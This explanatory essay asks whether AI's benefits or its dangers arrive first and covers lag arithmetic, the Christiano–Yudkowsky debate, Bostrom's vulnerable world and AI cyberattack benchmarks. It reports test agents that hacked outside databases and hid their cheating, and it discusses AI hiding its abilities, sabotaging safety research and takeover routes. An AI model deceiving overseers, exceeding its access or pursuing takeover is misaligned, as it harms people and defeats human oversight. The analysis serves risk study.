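# Whether beneficial AI capabilities arrive before dangerous ones, and whether abundance reduces misuse

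## What it means for one capability to arrive before another

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on timing. General-purpose AI systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. As they improve, they may speed up medical research and automate much of the economy. They may also help people build weapons or break into computer networks, and some may cause damage without being told to. Forecasters disagree about whether the benefits or the harms will come first, and about whether the wealth that AI may create would weaken people's motives for using it to harm others.

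The two questions can be answered independently, because timing concerns what people and machines can do, while abundance concerns what people want to do. Cures could arrive ten years before cheap bioweapons, and some rich people could still want to kill. Or the dangers could come first, and prosperity could later shrink terrorist groups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes the effective capability of someone who uses AI as depending on what that person can do unaided, what the AI system can do, and what outside access they have together. These are all means. The harmful aim comes from the user, so a change in motive could prevent an attack even if the means stayed the same. By the same reasoning, abundance offers no obvious protection against a harm that doesn't begin with a human motive.

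### The terms

A *beneficial capability* is something an AI system can do whose main use improves health, knowledge or living standards, such as translation. A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, through a person's misuse or through the system's own actions. One example is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence that over 100 experts helped prepare.

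Many capabilities are *dual use*, meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of an AI system that finds flaws in software. Once a flaw is found, the software's owner can repair it or an attacker can exploit it.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to harm others. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run complete attacks on roughly 30 targets around the world (Help Net Security, *The exploit gap is closing*, 2026).

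An *autonomous harmful agent* is an AI system that takes a harmful course of action over many steps with little or no human direction. Suppose a company tells such a system to cut its computing bill, and the system breaks into a stranger's servers to run the company's work for free, though nobody wanted it to break in. This category can overlap with misuse, since a person can also launch an agent to do harm and then leave it alone.

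Having a capability is also different from doing harm with it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks". They listed dangerous capabilities separately because these can lead to harm through misuse, through a system's pursuit of unintended goals, or by accident, though they acknowledge that the two entries overlap. A forecast that "the dangers come first" may therefore refer to dangerous capabilities or to the harm that results from them, and years may separate the two.

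### Four dates

One could date a capability's arrival in at least four ways: when somebody demonstrates it, when a given group gains access to it, when that group starts using it, or when that use has effects an outsider can measure.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain for harms, from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. In its example, a criminal uses a language model to write tailored deceptive emails. The initial harm occurs when an email works and the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files. The wider impact comes later, if a foreign state buys the files and builds the weapon. Benefits pass through comparable stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention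 of a method from the making of products, the decision to use them, and the spread of that use through society. They define adoption as use rather than availability. Even after people start using a technology, its benefits can take decades to appear. Electric generators were commonplace for nearly 40 years before the gains showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

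"In use" also needs a threshold. The same essay cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The year of adoption therefore depends on whether one counts users or hours.

Whether benefits came first can therefore depend on whether we date a capability by its demonstration or by its effects. Language models that translate well also write persuasively, and Bernardi and colleagues judged in 2024 that the leading models were already about as persuasive as people. Translation was thus not demonstrated much earlier than the persuasive writing a propagandist would want, but its effects did come first. Translators have seen substantial job losses, a sign that customers use machine translation, whereas *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, lists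 election manipulation among the risks that many people thought imminent and that have not materialised.

Software security shows the opposite pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. Defenders had access to the capability and used it first, but it had barely begun to protect software. Of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source maintainers by 22 May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 with a confirmed repair.

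People disagree about how fast AI will change the world partly because they disagree about how long a capability takes to spread after it is first demonstrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the "diffusion crux". People who expect slow change point to regulatory approval, legal liability and the reorganisation of firms, which take time however capable the system is. People who expect rapid change point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a sufficiently capable system might remove the obstacles to its own deployment, which would make earlier technologies a poor guide. The two groups could agree on the month in which someone will demonstrate a capability and still disagree by decades about when its effects will follow.

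### The arithmetic of lags

Two intervals connect these dates. The *access lag* is the time from the first demonstration of a capability until a given group can use it. The *adoption lag* is the time from having access until the effects are felt in the world. So, for any one group:

date of effect = date of demonstration + access lag + adoption lag

The *exposure window* is the period in which a harm is possible and the protection against it is not yet in place:

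exposure window = date protection is in place − date harm becomes possible

Suppose that in month 0 a laboratory demonstrates a system that finds software flaws. Defenders get it immediately and finish their repairs in month 9, so their access lag is zero and their adoption lag is nine months. Attackers get the system in month 5 and need a month to turn its findings into working attacks, so harm becomes possible in month 6. The exposure window is therefore three months (9 − 6), even though defenders had the system first and used it first.

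The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change to the example | Protection in place | Harm possible | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Defenders wait two months for access | Month 11 | Month 6 | 5 months |
| Defenders finish repairs in five months | Month 5 | Month 6 | None, with a month to spare |
| Attackers have access from month 0 | Month 9 | Month 1 | 8 months |
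| Attackers have access only in month 8 | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |
| Attackers need three months to mount an attack | Month 9 | Month 8 | 1 month |
| The demonstration comes a year later | Month 21 | Month 18 | 3 months |

The fourth row shows what happens if the laboratory publishes the system as an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The last row shows that postponing the whole sequence by a year does not change the window unless somebody uses the year to shorten the repairs. When both sides depend on the same demonstration, its date cancels out of the subtraction, leaving only the difference between the defenders' total lag and the attackers' total lag.

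Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In the example, it is the five months before attackers have the system. She argues that the buffer is temporary because the price of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it, even as the price of the very best model keeps rising. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay wide availability, and better forecasts can let defenders start before the demonstration. If a forecast let defenders do three months of the work in advance, they would finish repairs in month 6 and the window would close, even if attackers got the system no later than before.

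*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) likewise holds that society's protective measures depend on the time between when a laboratory discloses a capability to governments and when that capability spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors. The paper uses "adaptation lag" to mean that safety measures and rules trail behind what AI can do. Despite the similar name, this is closer to the exposure window than to the adoption lag.

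The choice of starting date for a window is partly a matter of convention. The idea of a window comes from computer security, where Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure* counts it from when the flaw first exists until users have installed the repair. ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, starts a similar "risk window" when the flaw is publicly announced. In the invented case, the window is four months if counted from when the attackers gain access and three if counted from their first possible attack. Two analysts with identical data can therefore publish different windows, and comparing those windows means little until the analysts agree on the starting date.

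The calculation also treats the lags as independent, but they often aren't. ACM Queue describes how attackers can compare the code before and after a published patch and work out an attack from the difference, so a defender who moves quickly may shorten the attackers' lag too. Defenders also fix flaws gradually. By month 6 they may have fixed the worst two-thirds, and three months of exposure would then matter much less than its length suggests.

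When a harmful capability arrives before a defence against it, attackers have an opportunity to do harm, but they may not take it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries counted by the security firm VulnCheck. Chan and colleagues raise the more contentious possibility that a harmful capability could arrive well before any defence and still go unused because using it would be catastrophic for everyone. Some scholars think nuclear weapons have kept the peace in this way, but others disagree.

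### Order, gradualness and distance from now

People who want a risky technology to come later may want one of several different things, and the invented case helps to separate them.

*Ordering* is whether the technology arrives before or after a particular development that makes it safer. The number of years until either arrives is only a rough proxy for this. In the table, the defenders who finish in five months have the order they need even though the laboratory delayed nothing. *Differential technology development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, aims to get this order right. For dual-use capabilities, Chan and colleagues ask whether defenders can deploy their applications before harmful uses spread.

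*Gradualness* refers to the size of the steps in which a capability arrives. Suppose the flaw-finder comes in three versions, three months apart, and each exposes a further third of the flaws. If repair time is proportional to the number of flaws, defenders clear each batch in three months, while attackers still need six months from each release to exploit it. The repairs finish in month 9, as before, but defenders fix every batch before attackers can use it. Small steps also show people what they are dealing with while there is still time to respond. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a work of economic theory, mainly studies the value of learning from a slow expansion. It then adds mitigation by assuming that a harmful technology can become harmless, at a rate that stays the same or falls as its use grows. Limiting use then gives people more time to learn and can also make the harm easier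 to fix.

*Distance from now* is the time left before a capability arrives. A later arrival leaves room for laws, norms and research that nobody has thought of yet, so it protects against a wider range of problems than a particular ordering does, though less precisely. Delay also gives people more time to build other dangerous technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying advanced AI by another year might well reduce the total risk of catastrophe, but that AI safety research probably has diminishing returns, so at some point another year would add more risk from those technologies than the research would remove.

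Delay can also increase the danger from AI itself. If a stage of development takes 12 months and carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster each month, the total risk is about 21 per cent. If slowing down halves the monthly risk but extends the stage to 36 months, the total rises to about 30 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of AI development. When the productivity of safety research is only a quarter of the model's fitted value, a rule that slows development to keep risk under a ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and modelling the safety technology differently can change whether such a rule raises or lowers that probability.

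The speed of AI progress still affects order, because it does not shorten every lag equally. If every lag in the invented case halved, protection would be in place after four and a half months, harm would be possible after three, and the window would shrink to a month and a half. If only the attackers' lags halved, the window would double to six months. Chan and colleagues think this uneven change is a real possibility, since human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI progress does. A forecaster who cares about order therefore needs to know which of two particular developments will come first, and even an accurate estimate of when advanced AI will arrive is not enough to determine that.

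## The view that benefits come first

Several of the best arguments for expecting AI's benefits before its worst dangers come from people who are not especially hopeful about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make much of the case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, yet they expect the benefits to take decades and call them "not guaranteed". Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. All three still give reasons why useful capabilities might mature first, based on what customers pay for, what an attack needs besides software, how reliable a system has to be, and how early AI can help with research. Any one of these reasons could be wrong even if the others are right.

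### What customers pay for

An AI company makes money when its systems write working software or answer customers' questions correctly, so it trains them to do those things. Harmful use is a smaller market, and its customers have to hide from the police and from the AI company, which can close their accounts. If AI systems improve fastest at the work that earns the most money, they should become good at useful work before they become good at harm.

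Christiano applies this reasoning to manipulation in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system with a human-like mix of abilities might surpass people at research and persuasion around the same time. But if developers want research, they will train systems mainly on research, give them research tools and have many of them collaborate. Christiano therefore thinks AI is likely to surpass people at research before it does at persuasion.

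Customers also want systems they can control. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They imagine someone sending a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a more important job. Their real-world example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. A regulator revoked Cruise's licence, though, so the example shows a regulated market rather than a free one. They accept that market forces were arguably not enough in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular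 product.

Christiano is less confident about market discipline, because he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't make them solve it in time. A commenter on his post disagrees about some products, arguing that nobody could deploy a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things. But customers can only reject misbehaviour they can see, and a system that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise would pass every commercial test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they expect advances in AI to also make it easier to detect.

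The size of the harmful market is also hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though armed forces are rich, lawful customers for systems that kill. According to a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of an environmental think tank, the Breakthrough Institute, militaries around the world are already building autonomous weapons that use AI.

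The demand argument is weakest where paid work and harm require the same skills. In a later edition of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky says that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If a model learns to break into networks as a by-product of learning to write software, low demand for break-ins won't delay that ability.

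### What an attack needs besides software

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that someone who wants to release a disease needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how (skill learned by doing) as well as instructions. Their earlier essay argues that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against a bioterrorist whether the instructions came from an AI model or a website.

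Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of four things: instructions, materials, equipment and practical skill. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all four is one in 10,000. A model that supplies perfect instructions raises it to one in 1,000. The attack is still unlikely, as people who expect benefits first point out, but it is ten times as likely as before. A model that could also teach the practical skill would raise the chance to one in 100.

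The Breakthrough Journal essay recommends studying "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes". It discusses a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, which ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads. The essay argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. A shortage of materials can therefore rule out the worst outcome but still allow a catastrophe.

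The essay analyses the conditions that led to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. According to the essay, earlier training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, switched off its usual safeguards and confined them in a poorly secured enclosure. Without some of these conditions, the attack might not have happened. But the need for special conditions is less reassuring because OpenAI brought them together in its own testing, with no malicious actor involved.

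Attacks on computers need few physical ingredients, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow organisational changes that hold back legitimate users. A capable enough AI system might also acquire the physical ingredients for other attacks by itself. Yudkowsky imagines one that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins, which form a microscopic factory. Such a system would have to be able to design working nanomachines. For less capable systems, the need for materials and equipment remains an obstacle, which governments can strengthen by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

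### How reliable a system has to be

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and a single error ruins the job, the chance that the system finishes without supervision is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A person who checks every step and repairs the failures will finish the job every time, making one repair on average. If each step takes an hour by hand and ten minutes to check, the supervised job takes about 4 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 hours.

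| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps unsupervised | Average repairs under supervision | Average time under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 10 | 13 h 20 min |
| 80% | 1% | 4 | 7 h 20 min |
| 95% | 36% | 1 | 4 h 20 min |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 3 h 32 min |

At 80 per cent, the system saves its user nearly two-thirds of the work, while an agent working alone almost always fails. People who expect benefits first think that catastrophic harm by an autonomous agent belongs at the demanding end of this table, because the agent has to complete a long series of steps while people try to stop it. A bank may freeze its account, or a supplier may ask for a licence, and each obstacle makes the remaining steps less likely to succeed.

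Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it can do reliably the "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous. The gap therefore delays some benefits as well as some harms.

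Supervision only helps if the user notices the failures, which can be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The early benefits should therefore come mostly from work that is quick to check, such as writing a program that the user can run.

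A criminal can also supervise an AI system and fix its mistakes. The reliability argument is therefore a much better reason to think that autonomous harmful agents might come late than to think that misuse would.

Attackers may also be able to retry cheaply. An attack that works 36 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time. How much retrying helps depends on whether failure has consequences. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker stopped for good, then

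chance of eventual success = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 36 per cent and *d* at zero, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If half of all failures end the campaign, the chance of success falls to about 53 per cent. For the system that gets 80 per cent of steps right, the chance is then about 2 per cent. Retrying is most useful against targets such as poorly monitored computers, where a failed attempt may have no consequences for the attacker.

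Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody would get 1,000 failed attempts at destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, because people would notice. He is discussing developers who might want to stop dangerous AI projects, but the same would apply to an attacker attempting something on that scale.

The advantage of supervised use also shrinks as agents get better at correcting their own errors, an improvement developers have strong commercial reasons to make. If the 95 per cent system corrected four-fifths of its errors, its success rate would rise to 99 per cent a step, and it would finish the 20 steps alone 82 per cent of the time.

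### Research help before the power to overpower people

Christiano argues that AI systems will become very useful for research before they can overpower humanity. He expects them to suggest ideas, find problems with those ideas and propose changes, all in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

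He doesn't think a system could easily hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Developers keep training systems to produce impressive results, and training would weed out any system that held back. So systems that can do slightly less impressive things should appear before one that can develop molecular nanotechnology.

Benefits arriving first would not guarantee safety. Christiano says that by the time an AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have transformed research or be able to "kill humans in more boring ways". He also thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world could become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, which could leave little time to use the early benefits.

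Yudkowsky had set out the main objection in the essay that Christiano was answering. He grants that weaker systems will come first and that people can learn a great deal from them safely, but he doubts that anything these systems can do would be enough. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer can't solve this just by building a harmless system, because someone else will still build a dangerous one. It would have to stop all the others, which Yudkowsky thinks would take something about as drastic as destroying every GPU. He gives that example to indicate the scale of action needed, not as a plan.

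Yudkowsky calls an action "pivotal" if it is strong enough to prevent any other AI from destroying the world. A system that could take such an action could also kill everyone. It would no longer be too weak to be dangerous, so its builders would have to make it safe by design, as with a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak uses".

Christiano argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the risk gradually, so no single action has to eliminate it. They could improve alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a dangerous system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems had already fixed the easy software flaws and taken the most profitable work, a dangerous system would find less to steal or earn. Christiano is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky that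 ordinary government policy can control dangerous AI.

One commenter on Christiano's post doubts that people would let their AI systems use up all these opportunities. People might not trust even a well-behaved system to guard nuclear weapons, and they might refuse to release self-copying defensive machines into the environment even if nothing else could stop hostile ones. An AI outside human control wouldn't have these limits, and it could choose the kind of attack that was hardest to defend against. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that it may be difficult to carry out plans that use AI to prepare defences. Developers would have to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people.

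Christiano has a good answer to the claim that rapid self-improvement would leave no time for AI to help with alignment, which is that the same systems would speed up both alignment and capabilities research. But, as with the software flaws and their repairs, speeding up both equally shortens the time between them without changing which finishes first. If alignment research was going to finish second, it still will unless AI speeds it up more than capabilities research, or people direct more of AI's help towards it.

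### What this view predicts

If AI improves fastest at the skills that attract the most money, it should surpass people at research before it surpasses them at manipulation. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. Someone who expects skills to transfer freely between tasks would instead predict that AI will improve at manipulation as fast as it does at research. Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed by persuasion experiments in which a model tries to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised more money than human fundraisers would not disprove their forecast.

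If materials and practical skill are the main obstacles to biological attacks, the number of attacks should depend more on how well governments control those materials than on which AI models the public can use. Several attacks by people with no laboratory training, in countries where the controls had not weakened, would be strong evidence against this. If the reliability argument is right, serious early harm should come mostly from people supervising AI systems in settings where failed attempts have few consequences, and unsupervised agents should cause large-scale harm only after supervised use has become valuable in many fields.

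The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is harder to settle by watching events. A long record of AI safely helping with research would fit both positions, because Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to be harmless. They differ more clearly about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to more capable ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous, and thinks others may return after they seem fixed. If Christiano is right, many of the problems that researchers fix in weaker systems should stay fixed as systems become more capable.

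## The view that dangers come first

People who expect AI's dangers to come first can accept that companies build what customers pay for. But they think the order depends more on how many people have to agree before a capability has any effect, and on how easily a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded.

### One willing person

A new medicine reaches patients only after trials, a regulator's approval and somebody's decision to pay for it, and a refusal at any stage can stop it. An attack needs only one person who is both able and willing to carry it out. Suppose that one person in a million would use a certain weapon, and that people decide independently. If *N* people can make the weapon, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

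1 − 0.999999ᴺ

This is about 10 per cent when 100,000 people can make it, 63 per cent when a million can, and almost 100 per cent when ten million can.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent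 of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Some people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

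A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if each use does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

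Reducing the number of willing people might not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the group would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people a disaster would require. It might take one or it might take thousands. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over *k* powers of ten, halving the group removes only the cases in which the number required lies between half the group and all of it:

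share of risk removed ≈ log₁₀(2) / *k* ≈ 0.30 / *k*

This gives 10 per cent for three powers of ten and 5 per cent for six. The calculation is the same whether prosperity, policing or persuasion halves the group.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't imply that dangers come before benefits, since a technology that would destroy civilization by default could follow thousands of beneficial ones. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does give a reason to expect that people would use an easy and highly destructive capability very soon after it became available. The comparison with medicine is selective, because many beneficial uses of AI need no permission. For example, a programmer can use an AI system to write code as soon as the system is available.

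In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn is a crude model of invention. He argues that technologies grow out of earlier ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. He also denies that the destructive group is fixed, proposing that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it and that limiting their influence would shrink it. The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's work before its journal publication. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way.

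Bostrom calculates that Ćirković's proposal would achieve little once anyone could use the weapon. But he allows that a dangerous technology might at first require special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening them could then reduce the risk substantially. The argument from permission is therefore strongest for weapons that are easy to make from the start. Biological weapons don't yet seem to be among them, because making them takes materials and practical skill.

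### What a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well, so there must be a way to score the attempts. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone can agree on and that a computer can check in seconds, many at a time. The score should also track quality closely and show which of two answers is better.

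Breaking into a computer meets most of Wei's conditions. An attack either works or it doesn't, and a machine can try thousands of variations. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), describes the results as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Showing that a system is secure is much harder, because the system has to withstand every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Likewise, no quick test can show that a drug is safe for people who will take it for years. AI might therefore become good at breaking into computers before it becomes good at security or medicine, even if customers value those more.

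*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It used 541 real attacks and gave the agents copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 37.5 per cent at finding flaws, 43.7 per cent at exploiting them and 23.4 per cent at repairing them. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions go through. Many repairs failed because they stopped the attack by breaking the contract.

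| Model | Stopped the attack | Also kept legitimate use working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

These results support the view that repair is harder than attack, but they aren't good evidence that the difficulty of checking repairs is the reason. The agents had a tool that replayed both the attack and the legitimate transactions, so they could test their repairs easily, and they still did badly. The scores for attack and repair also aren't directly comparable. An attack earned partial credit for the share of the real attacker's profit it obtained, while a repair either passed or failed, and only 94 of the contracts were suitable for the repair test.

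*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 90.2 per cent at repairing flaws on EVMbench, an earlier benchmark, once the testers told it which mechanism was broken. If finding the flaw is the hard part, better AI helps attackers and defenders alike. But the same model repaired no more than a quarter of Huang and colleagues' contracts, even though they told it the type and location of each flaw. EVMbench used flaws from code-auditing competitions rather than attacks on contracts in use, which may explain some of the difference.

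Checking can also become easier. Wei points out that work done in advance can help, for example when programmers write thorough tests before they need them. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from a computer security institute at the Austrian university JKU, explains that defenders can run a working attack to test whether a flaw is still there. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that machine checking will spread from mathematics and programming to all other knowledge work as language models get better at judging whether something is correct.

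A more basic problem is that the tasks that are easy to check aren't always the harmful ones. Mathematical proofs and ordinary software are useful and fairly easy to check, while biological weapons can't be tested quickly in large numbers. If Wei is right, AI should become good at mathematics, programming and computer break-ins relatively early, and at medicine and biological weapons relatively late, so some benefits would come early along with some dangers.

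### Which research speeds up first

Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment in time depends on whether it speeds up safety research or capabilities research more. The January 2026 essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research.

The author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that might make it easier to automate. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighted five to three. The weighted average was 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, a gap of 1.24 points. The table shows the average scores for each group and how much each factor contributes to the gap.

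| Factor (a high score favours automation) | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to capabilities lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine work more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Company incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
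| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether a change has worked, but their need for a lot of computing power, which extra AI workers can't supply, nearly cancels out this advantage. Doubling the weight on computing power would reduce capabilities' lead over safety to about 0.14 points. Although capabilities areas scored higher on average, improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, scored 5.37, lower than three of the five safety areas. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on new insights and it is hard to tell whether one is making progress.

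The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The author also acknowledges that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The model leaves out human bottlenecks and how easily researchers can divide work among many AI systems. More capable AI might also speed up every area almost at once, which would make the order matter less. The scores only rank the areas, so a lead of 1.24 points could correspond to a few months or several years.

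One commenter argues that feedback in capabilities research will get worse as AI improves. To find out whether a change has made a system better at week-long tasks, researchers may have to wait a week or find a quicker substitute. Many alignment experiments could still take minutes or hours. If this made feedback equally good for capabilities and alignment researchers, the lead would fall to about 0.06 points. The commenter makes exceptions for pre-training, which already has a quick measure of progress, and for efficiency work, where researchers hold the system's ability constant.

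Quick experiments might not answer the question that matters most for safety, though. The same commenter says the natural test of whether a system is aligned would be to let it become powerful enough to take over and see whether it does. Researchers can't run that test, so they have to rely on substitutes, which may give fast results without showing how a much more powerful system would behave.

The commenter also objects that AI systems may not try to sabotage safety research. The author replies that removing this factor doesn't change the conclusion. By the published scores, removing it would leave a lead of 0.94 points. Another commenter, Ben West, points out that large amounts of mediocre work can be valuable in some fields. Thousands of crude examples of an AI hiding a security hole in a program could help researchers develop ways to catch this. The author agrees that this would favour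 some safety research, but says it doesn't affect the overall conclusion.

### Superintelligence before alignment

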